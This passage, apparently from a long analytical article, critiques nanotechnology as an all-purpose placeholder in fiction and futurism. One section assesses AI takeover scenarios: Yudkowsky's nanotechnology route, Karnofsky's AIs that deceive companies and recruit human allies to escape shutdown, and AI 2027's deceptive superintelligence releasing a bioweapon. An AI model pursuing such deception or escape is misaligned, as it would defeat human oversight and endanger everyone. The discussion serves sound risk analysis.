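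Paul Lucas enjoyed the book but, in his review for Strange Horizons, objected that it treats nanotechnology as an "unstoppable, invulnerable force". In one scene, a spray of tiny machines eats through the hulls of warships while the crews look on helplessly. Lucas suggests they could electrify the hull, use lasers and magnetic fields to drive the machines away, try strong disinfectants, or release disassemblers of their own. The crews couldn't use disassemblers, because their government has rejected the technology, but the other ideas seem worth trying. Readers can't tell whether they would work, since the novel gives the machines no known weakness.

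Lucas also noticed that the characters have gravity control and faster-than-light travel, which would probably change society just as much. Stross mentions these in passing but spends many pages on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. This is some evidence that a popular idea can crowd out others, even within one book.

Fourmilab, reviewing the same novel, points out that Stross's task was hard because science fiction depends on extrapolation, which a singularity defeats. Stross gets round this partly by showing the Festival from the viewpoint of people who don't understand it.

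Leaving the machine unexplained can also help a story. Crooked Timber's *Why you should read Charles Stross* (2009) makes this point about Iain Banks, whose Culture novels describe a society without scarcity. If an author can "magic away resource constraints", politics becomes a matter of identity and free will, and the author can examine these on their own, much as physicists ignore friction to study other forces. Nancy Kress also removes scarcity in "Nano Comes to Clifford Falls", where a small town receives four machines that make whatever people order, and she uses them to explore what happens when nobody has to work. This is a good defence of the fiction, but it doesn't justify citing the fiction as a forecast, because Banks and Kress chose to remove scarcity and didn't need to show that it would disappear.

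### Novels that give the machines a cost

*The Diamond Age* (1995) shows that an author gains by deciding where the atoms come from. In Stephenson's novel, a network called the Feed pipes sorted molecules into homes, where "matter compilers" turn them into goods. Anyone can get free food from a public compiler, which makes good rice but turns out green vegetables as a paste. Tiny airborne machines attack and defend the city, and the remains of destroyed machines settle on the poorer districts like soot.

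These details also shape the politics. *Toward a Postsingular General Economy*, a chapter published in 2013, points out that free goods make this society more conservative. The neo-Victorians run the Feed, which everyone else depends on, so their opponents want the Seed, a rival technology that would work without any network. Replacing "nanotechnology" with "magic" would remove the reason for a Feed and most of the reason for the conflict. Stephenson is less careful about the Seed, which would need energy and equipment to find and sort its own molecules.

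Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a 1983 story that he expanded into a novel in 1985, appeared before Drexler's book. A researcher engineers intelligent cells, which escape and spread through humanity like an epidemic. Bear doesn't need to explain their fuel or how they copy themselves, because ordinary cells already eat and divide. Their rate of growth is also plausible. A human cell in a laboratory dish divides about once a day, and at that rate one cell could multiply to the number in a human body in about six weeks. The least convincing part is that anything so small could think. The ending, however, hardly fulfills a familiar wish, since the cells destroy humanity as we know it and seem to carry people into a new form of existence.

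Linda Nagata's *The Bohr Maker* (1995) is nearer to the magical end. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the novel's world as so full of nanotechnology "that its effects seem supernatural". Government restrictions are the main limit on the machines. A legal limit can produce a good plot, but readers learn little from it about what the machines could do if the law failed.

Readers can use numbers to check a story. In Rudy Rucker's satire "Chu and the Nants", the United States sends self-copying machines to Mars, where they eat the planet in two years and form a shell around the inner solar system. Pulling Mars apart against its own gravity would take about 5 × 10³⁰ joules, more than three million times the energy the planet receives from sunlight in two years. A shell that had already spread out could collect enough energy, but the first machines could not. This doesn't harm a satire,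 but it would be a serious objection to an engineer's proposal.

### A future too bright to describe

Colin Milburn's *Nanovision* (2008) studies how scientists, salespeople and novelists write about nanotechnology. Raulerson's review, *A Poke in the Eye with a Sharp Spike* (2011), explains the book's central metaphor, which Milburn puts as "the imagination of nanotechnology creates its own blindness". The coming change looks so bright to these writers that they can see only that it is coming. They call some kind of singularity inevitable but can't describe the world that would follow.

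Raulerson adds that Moravec and Kurzweil argue in a circle, because they infer the singularity from the assumption that progress can't be stopped, then use the singularity to show where progress has to lead. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, similarly complains that Kurzweil chooses which past events count as milestones, which gives him plenty of room to fit them to his curve. This makes the good fit less impressive, though it doesn't make the curve wrong.

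Stephens also quotes a passage from Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* in which a few travellers wake up fifty million years in the future and find that everyone else has gone. One of them guesses that, after people had learned to increase their own intelligence, they could soon achieve "any goal you can state objectively, without internal contradictions". If that were true, there would be so few limits on what people could do that we could predict their actions only by knowing what they wanted. A writer with no other information will probably supply the wants of their own time. The passage relies on greater intelligence and doesn't mention nanotechnology, so superintelligence can cause the same problem.

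In a passage that Ball quotes, Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that nanotechnology would help to "combat poverty, clean up our environment, overcome disease, extend human longevity". Scientific American suggests that much of nanotechnology's appeal lies in getting what you want "effortlessly and at minimal cost". Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity Isn’t Going to Happen* says that a person is in "the fog of Singularity thinking" if their story about the future fixes today's problems and no new ones arise.

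The test is fair about new problems. Someone who predicted in 1900 that cars would help people travel faster would have been right, but would have missed traffic jams and the growth of suburbs. The test is less fair about old problems, because a forecast isn't wrong just because people want it to come true. People wanted clean water, for example, and eventually built sewers. Drexler would also pass most of the test, because he warned of runaway replicators in the same book in which he promised abundance.

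### How non-fiction borrows from novels

In *Bridging the Gaps*, José López (2004) examines how claims like these become believable outside fiction. He uses the critics' term "novum", the one invented change around which a science-fiction writer builds a world. The world seems coherent because everything in it follows from the novum, even if the novum itself makes no sense. López thinks writers on nanotechnology use the same device to cross the gap between what laboratories can do now and what the writers promise for later.

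He finds it in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler retells the history of technology as a history of arranging atoms, from flint arrowheads to aluminium spacecraft, and says that the sick, the old and the injured all suffer from "misarranged patterns of atoms". Once readers accept this, a machine that arranges atoms looks like the answer to almost everything. Drexler's statement is true but explains very little. A bad novel is a misarranged pattern of letters, but someone with a machine that can print any letter anywhere would still have to work out which letters make a better one. Doctors would likewise have to find out which arrangement of atoms is healthy and how to reach it without killing the patient.

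López's other example is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a report from a 2001 workshop that the US National Science Foundation co-sponsored. It comes from the scientific mainstream, which generally kept its distance from Drexler. One contributor expected intelligent machines to "eradicate poverty and usher in a golden age for all humankind". Others proposed a device called The Communicator, which would remove barriers between people and might eventually link their brains directly. None of this required Drexler's assembler, so the habit doesn't depend on any one design.

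López worries most about the effect on public debate. If an invention is bound to arrive, people can discuss only how to prepare for it. If it will end poverty, other remedies for poverty look like a waste of time, and anyone who opposes it seems cruel. Critics may then feel they can respond only by predicting an equally sweeping disaster, such as gray goo. He thinks novelists do better because they use the future to look at the present, whereas the promoters mistake the story for foresight.

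This is a good account of why the claims persuade people, but it can't show that they are false. López accepts that all science relies on narrative, and he sets aside the question of whether assemblers would work. He is also a little unfair to Drexler about inevitability. The passage he quotes, in which Drexler imagines great-grandchildren asking what life was like before "the Breakthrough", begins "If we succeed (and if you survive)".

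### Nordmann on extrapolation and trust

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised the whole idea of a singularity. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he denies that technology is accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of information technology, and the nanotechnology around him had not affected his life. Readers replied with long lists of later inventions, but the dispute is hard to settle because the answer depends on who counts the inventions. One reader made the better point that past acceleration is only supporting evidence, and that the real question is whether anyone can build an AI that improves itself. Good's argument, for example, doesn't depend on past acceleration.

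Nordmann is more convincing about how people extend a curve. He says chip makers worried about whether nanotechnology could keep Moore's law going, while believers in the singularity accepted "as a given" that it could. They then applied the same exponential growth to biology, the study of the mind and nanotechnology itself. They were therefore using a curve that depended on nanotechnology as evidence for nanotechnology.

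Nordmann gives brain implants as another example. In 2002, people could send a computer 2 bits per minute through a direct link to the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and that the trend did not show how to change this.

The two figures don't support any particular forecast. If the rate kept growing 20-fold every four years, it would reach about 1.4 million bits per minute in 2020, which is hundreds of times faster than speech. If it kept rising by 38 bits per minute every four years, it would reach about 170. Neuralink's users had reached 8 bits per second, or 480 per minute, by 2025, which is between the two projections and far from both.

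Nordmann also explains why experts let such claims pass. Researchers are quick to question an extraordinary claim in their own field, but in a joint project they have to trust their colleagues' claims about other fields, and everyone has a reason to hope the combination will work. The singularity seems especially open to this problem. A computer scientist can leave the manufacturing to nanotechnology, and a nanotechnologist can leave the difficult designs to AI, so each can assume that the other field will solve their hardest problem even though nobody has worked out how.

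### Exploratory engineering

Drexler has a strong reply to much of this. He calls his method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physical law permits before anyone can build it. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him describing the aim as understanding "a subset of the potential capabilities of future levels of technology". An ordinary engineering design leads to a product, but an exploratory one leads, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce.

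His example is the space rocket. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large one, but engineers understood the physics and could estimate the strength and weight of aluminium structures. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, and burning the fuel reduces its mass from m₀ to m₁, the rocket gains a speed of

v = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. To get there, a single-stage rocket with a modest exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second would have to burn propellant until only 4.4 per cent of its starting weight was left. If its tanks and engines make up 8 per cent of that starting weight, it can't reach orbit.

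With two stages, each has to supply only 4.7 kilometres per second. Each burn leaves 20.9 per cent of the weight at the start of that burn, and dropping the empty tanks and engines reduces this to 12.9 per cent. After both stages, about 1.7 per cent of the launch weight is in orbit, so a 100-tonne rocket could carry about 1.7 tonnes.

The result is a lower bound, because better fuel or lighter tanks would only increase the load. The engineers therefore didn't have to predict either. Drexler left a similar margin when he assumed a billion atoms for his replicator. Such a margin helps only if every necessary part works, and nobody has shown that for his designs.

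The calculation also doesn't give the date of the first launch, the price, or what people would do in orbit. Drexler's supporters have usually accepted such limits. Oxford Martin School's *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), which announced one of his lectures, says that a method based on physics and engineering can answer "a limited yet illuminating range of questions". Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* says that its researchers paid special attention to the difference between curiosity-driven science and large engineering projects with a specific goal.

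Readers sometimes take Drexler's argument that future technology could do at least certain things to mean that it could do anything physics doesn't forbid. Futurismic, for example, quotes him on a "subset" of capabilities but concludes that our ideas about future technology should rest on whatever "lies within the bounds of what is possible by physical laws", which is a far larger set.

### Calculations that can be wrong

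*Nanosystems* answers the complaint about missing steps better than any novel could. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes and thinks that little in the book is "likely to be very wrong". He also accepts several of its economic consequences: factories would be not much bigger than their products, supply chains would be shorter, and making one more item would cost little more than its energy, cooling and raw materials. These predictions are testable, because Drexler would be wrong if nanofactories existed and their products cost a thousand times as much as the materials and energy.

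Hanson objects that Drexler gives no good reason to expect nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, except that someone who already had it could do many things quickly. Modern jets can circle the world in a couple of days, but that didn't let the first industrial country take over the world. In 2013, Hanson guessed that people had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that the rest would take one to three centuries. At a steady pace, his percentages give about 60 to 240 years. One reader replied that the estimate assumed human researchers, and that machine intelligence could speed up the work.

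He also accuses Drexler of "seriously wishful thinking" for expecting people to feel they had enough and lose interest in competing. He says most economists have given up on the idea that people stop wanting more once they are rich. So Drexler returns to familiar wishes when he moves from what machines could make to how people would behave.

In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Yudkowsky defends Drexler against the charge of pseudoscience. He argues that an untested extrapolation from known physics isn't pseudoscience, and that it is unscientific to declare nanomachines impossible on a whim. Critics can still use physics to argue that a design would fail. His argument is right, but it doesn't help much with the charge that the word "nanotechnology" replaces an explanation, because someone can make that charge and still believe that assemblers are possible.

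In Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy*, Drexler reverses the charge, arguing that forecasters who leave out molecular manufacturing are sticking to their old models from "habit and inertia", not because they have considered and rejected it. He has a point, since leaving a technology out of a forecast amounts to giving it no chance. But so far the forecasters who left it out have been more accurate, even if some of them had no good reason to do so.

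### When a placeholder is useful

A placeholder can be respectable if its author labels it and says what rules it follows. In 1866, Gregor Mendel explained inheritance in pea plants with paired "factors". He did not know what a factor was made of and left out most of the steps from factor to trait, but his rules correctly predicted that when hybrid plants fertilised themselves, about three-quarters of the offspring would show the dominant form of a trait and a quarter the other. If he had counted equal numbers, he would have had to give up the rules.

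Someone could treat nanotechnology in the same way, by assuming a machine that makes any product with a known design from purified chemicals, producing a kilogram an hour at a cost of $1 per kilogram. These are roughly Drexler's figures for his desktop factory. The machine would take about six weeks to make a one-tonne car, for $1,000. It couldn't make a cure for ageing, because nobody has a design for one. Economists could work with this assumption for years without knowing any chemistry, and engineers could correct the figures later.

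Stated rules also let readers find mistakes, which they cannot do with the statement that nanotechnology will change everything. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that assemblers that double every 15 minutes would number 68 billion after ten hours. Ten hours contain 40 such doublings, which would give about 1.1 trillion. The smaller figure comes from Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds, which somebody seems to have rounded to 15 minutes.

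Vinge's traveller also admits that he is using a placeholder when he says that the new world lies beyond our intelligence. But he gives no rules for it, and treating the future as unknowable can be another way to stop thinking about it.

### The complaint that survives

*Nanosystems* sets out the steps in detail, so the complaint that they are missing mostly doesn't apply to it. It does apply to many of the people who cite the book, who can explain how a machine might place an atom but say much less about how placing atoms would cure ageing or copy a mind. Still, a gap in the steps is less damaging than it first appears, since Mendel worked out rules of inheritance without knowing the mechanism behind them.

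The familiar wishes are a reason for caution, but they make a weak objection because nobody has shown that people would have imagined stranger futures without hearing of nanotechnology. It also helped Rucker imagine some very strange ones. The effect on policy may be more serious, as López and Nordmann argue, if people promised a future cure neglect a problem they could work on now.

The complaint about missing limits is the strongest. Success in the laboratory wouldn't answer it, because the more a technology can do, the less its existence tells us about how people will use it. *For FAI* records a related worry that, in arguments about AI risk, "invoking magic in your explanations" puts physicists off. The complaint applies less to Kurzweil because he gave dates, so his forecasts could be proved wrong, and several were. It applies most to writers who give no date, price or energy supply.

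A general technology can avoid this. A computer can run any program, but people can still make sensible forecasts about computing, because programs take time, memory and electricity. Nanotechnology could be just as general and still be useful in a forecast, as long as the forecaster says what the machines run on, how long they take, and at least one thing they can't make (Stephenson's compilers, for example, can't make decent green vegetables).

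## Nanotechnology in arguments about AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world's resources and people can't get it back. Anyone who thinks this could happen has to explain how a program in a data centre would acquire physical power. Yudkowsky's usual example is molecular nanotechnology, which would let an AI act quickly with very little human help.

### Rapid infrastructure

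In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, which would give it about 19,000 years of thinking time in a week. He expected it to look first for "rapid infrastructure", a way of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale, so that it wouldn't have to wait for people.

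Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology fitted this description because its basic operations are fast and because its machines could copy themselves using atoms as precise, ready-made parts. In his outline, the AI orders some laboratory work from ordinary commercial services, uses the product to build better machinery, and after about a week no longer needs human help. He added that this was only the plan he could think of, and that a mind with thousands of years to think might find a better one. He compared the search for a plan to a hacker combining several small weaknesses to take over a computer.

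In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky makes the general claim that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". He uses nanotechnology as an example because he thinks existing analysis already gives a lower bound on what physics allows, and that this bound is high enough for the AI to win.

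Independence matters because the AI would have to keep running after it defeated people. In a reply to this passage, AI Impacts pointed out that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like ours would probably doom itself as well, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace broken chips. With nanotechnology, the same machines could defeat people and then do their work.

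Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology to illustrate how hard it would be to make AI safe. He argues that the builders of a safe AI would need it to take some drastic action to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he doesn't recommend, is to have nanomachines destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. An AI that could do this could also kill everyone, and its builders couldn't train it on a million failed attempts, as they could with a board game. If nanotechnology turned out to be impossible, Yudkowsky would need a new example of how a safe AI could stop dangerous ones from being built, as well as of how an AI could kill everyone.

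### This route or some route

Someone can claim that a superintelligence would win by using nanotechnology, or make the weaker claim that it would find some way to win. The weaker claim is enough to conclude that a superintelligence could take over. If nanotechnology is only one example of how it might win, showing that nanotechnology wouldn't work doesn't refute that conclusion.

But Yudkowsky often makes the stronger claim that a takeover could happen without warning and start from little more than an internet connection. For this he needs a route that is fast and requires little human help, and far fewer routes meet those conditions. An AI that had to spend twenty years buying factories might still take over, but people would have time to notice.

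One commenter in *For FAI*, the LessWrong discussion from 2013, thought there were about a dozen technologies that an AI could use, so the chance that at least one would work was high. If each of twelve technologies has an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 72 per cent. However, the technologies probably share some obstacles, such as slow experiments. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that one such obstacle blocks all twelve, and that otherwise each has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. Each technology still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 47 per cent.

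### What the example costs

The writer who started the discussion in *For FAI* had some background in materials science and already believed that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning human institutions. Nanotechnology seemed to the writer irrelevant to this and much less likely than the AI itself. The writer compared building it to making Lego models by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded, and called it a burdensome detail, meaning one that makes a story more vivid but less probable.

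The point about probability is correct, since "an AI takes over using nanotechnology" can't be more likely than "an AI takes over". It is an objection to predicting nanotechnology, but not to offering it as one possibility. The damage to credibility is harder to avoid, because readers remember the example and judge the argument by it. The critic Émile Torres, for instance, has cited Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the risk from AI.

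Some commenters fell back on living cells as evidence that molecular machines are possible. A biologist answered that cells are also the best guide to the limits of such machines, and someone else pointed out that a jet can do things no bird can. The biologist agreed but said that jets depend on concentrated fuel and a large industry. This seems a good answer to the fast takeover scenario, because an AI with a few helpers and a laboratory would have neither.

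### "Diamondoid bacteria"

In a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials reported searching for the phrase. The physicist found no uses in the scientific literature and only a few on the web, all from Yudkowsky or people quoting him directly or indirectly. The earliest was a Twitter post from September 2021. "Diamondoid" is a real term, but chemists normally use it for a family of small, cage-shaped hydrocarbons, whereas supporters of molecular nanotechnology use it for almost any stiff, strongly bonded solid. The physicist objected that readers would take the full phrase for an established scientific term, find nothing when they looked it up, and conclude that someone had made it up.

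The physicist then reviewed the research closest to the idea, the diamond mechanosynthesis that Freitas and Merkle had promoted. The physicist went through the project's publications, worked through one representative paper in detail, and wrote to Moriarty about his failed experiments on diamond. The physicist guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all, and noted that Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Moriarty also thought the scenario was a very long way off.

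The essay called the field fairly dead, which no longer looks accurate now that a company has placed carbon atoms on silicon. But the new results don't bring a working factory close, and the essay's best argument doesn't depend on them. That argument is that an AI trying to build nanotechnology in secret would have to work at the pace of the people in a laboratory, unless somebody first built an automated one, which would also take people and probably several years.

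A commenter replied that the relevant question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, and guessed a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, though only 5 per cent for one made of diamondoid. The physicist doubted that so many superintelligences would exist soon or cooperate if they did. The commenter also allowed for nanotechnology being developed after a takeover. The physicist answered that an AI that could develop it only after defeating humanity couldn't use it to defeat humanity. This seems right, so the 50 per cent guess can't be used as the chance of a takeover by nanotechnology.

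The argument about laboratory time applies to any new technology, so it also weakens the claim that some fast route exists. Yudkowsky answers that smarter minds need less evidence. He notes in *AGI Ruin* that there is a theoretical limit, since one bit of information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose that exactly one of a trillion equally likely designs works. Forty ideal experiments, each halving the remaining designs, would be enough to find it. Testing one design at a time would take about 500 billion experiments on average. A superintelligence would presumably get much closer to forty than we could, but nobody knows how close the physics of small machines would allow it to get. It would also still have to wait for the chemical reactions in each experiment to finish.

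### A winning move that nobody can name

Defenders of the takeover argument often answer criticism of a particular route to takeover by saying that a weaker player can't predict how a stronger player will win. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess champion without knowing how. A player rated 800 Elo points below an opponent has an expected score of only about 1 per cent. One defender imagines a world in which a car killed Drexler before he thought of nanotechnology. People there might have considered only cyberwar when judging the danger from AI, without knowing what they had missed.

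This is a good reason not to treat any list of routes as complete, but it doesn't show that a further route exists. We can predict the result of a chess game because players of known strength have played many games from the same starting position. A champion who has only a king left can't checkmate anyone, however well they play. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because either player can force a draw. The comparison with chess therefore assumes that the AI starts from a position it can win, which is the point in dispute.

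Nanotechnology was supposed to show that an AI could have a way to take over. If physics allows the proposed machines, then such a way exists, at least for an AI that can build them in time. Someone who gives up this example can look for another one or appeal to the history of technology, but comparing the AI to a strong chess player doesn't show that a way to take over exists.

Yudkowsky also points out that a wolf cannot understand how a gun works. This is a real historical case of a weaker side losing to something it couldn't have foreseen. But our species existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone made a gun, so the case is little evidence of how quickly intelligence produces such technology. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in brains gave humans enormous power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, made a related objection, that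 Bostrom had ignored a much larger earlier increase in brain size and complexity. More intelligence doesn't necessarily bring a matching increase in power.

The reply about unnameable moves can also make the claim impossible to refute, if a plausible route counts as evidence for a takeover and the failure of a route counts for nothing. Under probability theory, if finding a convincing route would raise your estimate, searching and finding none must lower it. Suppose you think there is a 70 per cent chance that a fast route exists. If one does, people have a 60 per cent chance of finding a convincing example, and if none does, they have a 20 per cent chance of being taken in by a bad one. Finding a convincing example should then raise your estimate to about 88 per cent, while searching hard and finding nothing should lower it to about 54 per cent.

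A defender can say that people would be very unlikely to find the route even if it existed. If so, a failed search is only weak evidence that there is no route. But then a convincing example should also be weak evidence, unless people are much better at avoiding false routes than at finding real ones.

The claim becomes easier to test if its author says how long the AI has and what it starts with. For example, someone might claim that an AI with internet access and ten million dollars could become independent of human industry within a month. Researchers could then measure how long the necessary kinds of experiment take, and whether more capable AI systems need fewer of them. The results couldn't settle the question, but they could count against the claim.

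### Takeover by ordinary means

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without superintelligence or any exotic technology. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do and takes far more computing power to train than to run. By the estimates he uses, the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces and reserves, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and pay for more copies.

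People could switch off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent property for them, or deceive a company about what its own computers were doing. He expects people to do most of the preparation themselves, because putting AI in charge of more businesses, robots and weapons would be profitable. Like many rebels before a revolution, the AIs would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning together.

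All of these steps are familiar from human history, so Karnofsky's argument avoids nearly every objection that chemists and physicists have made. But it relies on a huge number of AIs cooperating against people, which he assumes at the outset and leaves to justify in later essays. He considers the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check, and answers that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that people don't and are willing to work together. That is true, but a plan involving hundreds of millions of AIs would be hard to keep secret if even a few of them preferred to warn their owners.

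His route is also slower and easier to see than Yudkowsky's, so it supports the conclusion that AI could defeat humanity, but not that it could do so without warning. The two accounts may describe AIs at different levels of power. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels. An AI at about the human level would have to rely on numbers and allies, while a much more capable one might not need them.

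### Robots and biology in 2025

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and several colleagues published in 2025, describes how superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2027. They tried to make the scenario as concrete and quantitative as possible, but called it one of many possible futures. In the ending where the United States races China, the US government industrialises rapidly using a superintelligent AI that is deceiving it. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues to expand. Robots do the work that nanotechnology did in Yudkowsky's story, and they come before the attack, which answers the point AI Impacts made. The takeover comes in mid-2030, about two and a half years after superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky's AI needed about a week to become independent.

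The scenario leaves out assemblers but still assumes very fast production. The AI spends about three months before the attack covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. If output doubled once a year, as in Binder's automated economy, it would grow by only 19 per cent in that time. Even a tenfold increase would require a doubling every four weeks. The AI could have a head start from the earlier build-up, but the speed of its factories' growth would still need explaining.

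*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of the scenario's pace but disputes its account of the attack. Buterin argues that a biological weapon is "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes, because the scenario gives extraordinary abilities only to the attacker, when the defenders would have advanced AI as well. His objection depends on the defenders' AI being on their side, which Karnofsky's argument assumes it wouldn't be. Buterin could make the objection only because the scenario named a weapon and a date, so an argument that leaves the winning move unnamed can't be criticised in the same way.

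Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also avoided nanotechnology in the main story of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that they deliberately didn't give the AI in this takeover scenario a general ability to build with atomic precision. They still expect a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology or something at least as powerful, but they say this guess "isn't critical" to their argument, because humanity would lose even in a world without such technology.

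The supplement makes a better case for nanotechnology than the old phrase did, because it points to living cells and also explains why a designer might improve on them. Evolution can reach a new design only through small steps that must each survive selection, so it misses machines that are useless until complete. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, which would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. They accept that this exact design might not work, but use it to show how far biology may be from the limits of physics.

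This is reasonable evidence that better machines are possible. It is much weaker evidence that an AI could invent them quickly, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect because they believe the task mostly requires thinking. They compare it to flight, where many designs failed but inventors needed only one that worked. But the Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, after designs based on published figures had performed worse than expected. A superintelligence might have needed far fewer tests, but the history of flight can't show whether it could have succeeded with almost none.

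The new scenario didn't satisfy every critic. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book isn't full of evidence, though its title would lead readers to expect that. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, though this doesn't make them wrong. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they were accepting only one kind of evidence. Nobody can observe a takeover in advance, so some indirect argument is unavoidable. But how fast experiments can run and how fast factories can grow are empirical questions, and the answers directly affect which takeover stories are believable.

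What governments should do also depends on how a takeover would happen. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, argues that even mildly different accounts of a takeover imply substantially different research and policy. Elsewhere in their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biolab. If so, governments would see very little before it was too late, and they would have to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. If a superintelligence needed years of robot production first, as in *AI 2027*, inspectors could count the factories and governments could limit how many of them AI controls.

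## Ways to speculate beyond the standard scenarios

Some people answer every question about life after a singularity with "nobody can know." Vinge encouraged this answer with his image of an opaque wall, and it can end a discussion as quickly as crediting everything to nanotechnology. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) explains that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one claim properly. Hanson therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them all, and the argument continued for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list.

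### The dispute over unknowability

Sandberg complained that many discussions stopped when somebody said that the world after a singularity was unpredictable. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". He thought the claim of unpredictability also made people feel helpless, because it made the singularity seem all-powerful and inevitable.

Hanson repeated the comparison and said that "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for many clever people. Bostrom used the same phrase about including unpredictability in the definition of a singularity. He pointed out that calling a singularity unknowable is a very strong claim, since it means nobody could ever have the knowledge, however hard they looked. If it were true, there would be no reason to try to make a singularity go well, because nobody could tell which actions would help.

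Vinge had argued partly by analogy that posthumans would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish don't understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly. People can understand things abstractly, he argued, and already have several sciences that study minds unlike their own. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, with no sharp limit beyond which we can foresee nothing.

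In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney uses a similar analogy between insects and humans to argue that limited understanding can still be useful. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, and that prediction works fairly well. Lice and cockroaches live successfully among people without knowing anything about human society. So we might predict some simple things about posthumans, including things that matter to our survival, without following their thoughts.

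This is a good argument, but it depends on experience that we would not have. Cockroaches have had thousands of years to adapt to people, while we would be meeting posthumans for the first time. In that respect we would be like the dodos, which had never met people and were not afraid of the sailors who killed them.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, asked what "unpredictable" means. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the polls could give Clinton a high probability of winning. A forecast is useful if it shows that some futures are more likely than others. Nielsen also described what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, that technology will eventually do anything physics allows, so there is no point in making predictions. He answered that even if technology could do all that, we know very little about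 what physics allows, so there is plenty to investigate.

In his replies, Vinge retreated to the milder claim that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He still leaned towards the stronger claim, mainly because of what might happen to personal identity. Engineers were designing networks in which processes constantly start, move and disappear. If some of those processes were as capable as people, the network might contain no lasting selves, and much of what we know about motives assumes a lasting self.

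But Vinge had also come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. In this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than ours, with extraordinarily good intuition working underneath it. He enjoyed speculating about such minds, and thought doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly.

The milder claim is easier to defend but much less informative. When Vinge told the mailing list that the posthuman world was "not at all specified or restricted", Hanson replied that he gave up. He had hoped to examine a specific theory, and Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson thought their real disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that they can't picture our descendants in a billion years. It is far more radical to say that superhuman machines will appear within a few decades and then change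 everything within a few years.

How much we can know about the world after a singularity also depends on the question. The speed of light will presumably be the same, but we may be unable to understand the best jokes. Most interesting questions fall between these, and several writers have suggested ways to approach them.

### Limits that apply to any mind

Nielsen proposed starting with what even a superintelligence could not do. One of his examples is sending signals faster than light, which is very probably impossible because, under special relativity, anyone who could do it could also send messages into the past.

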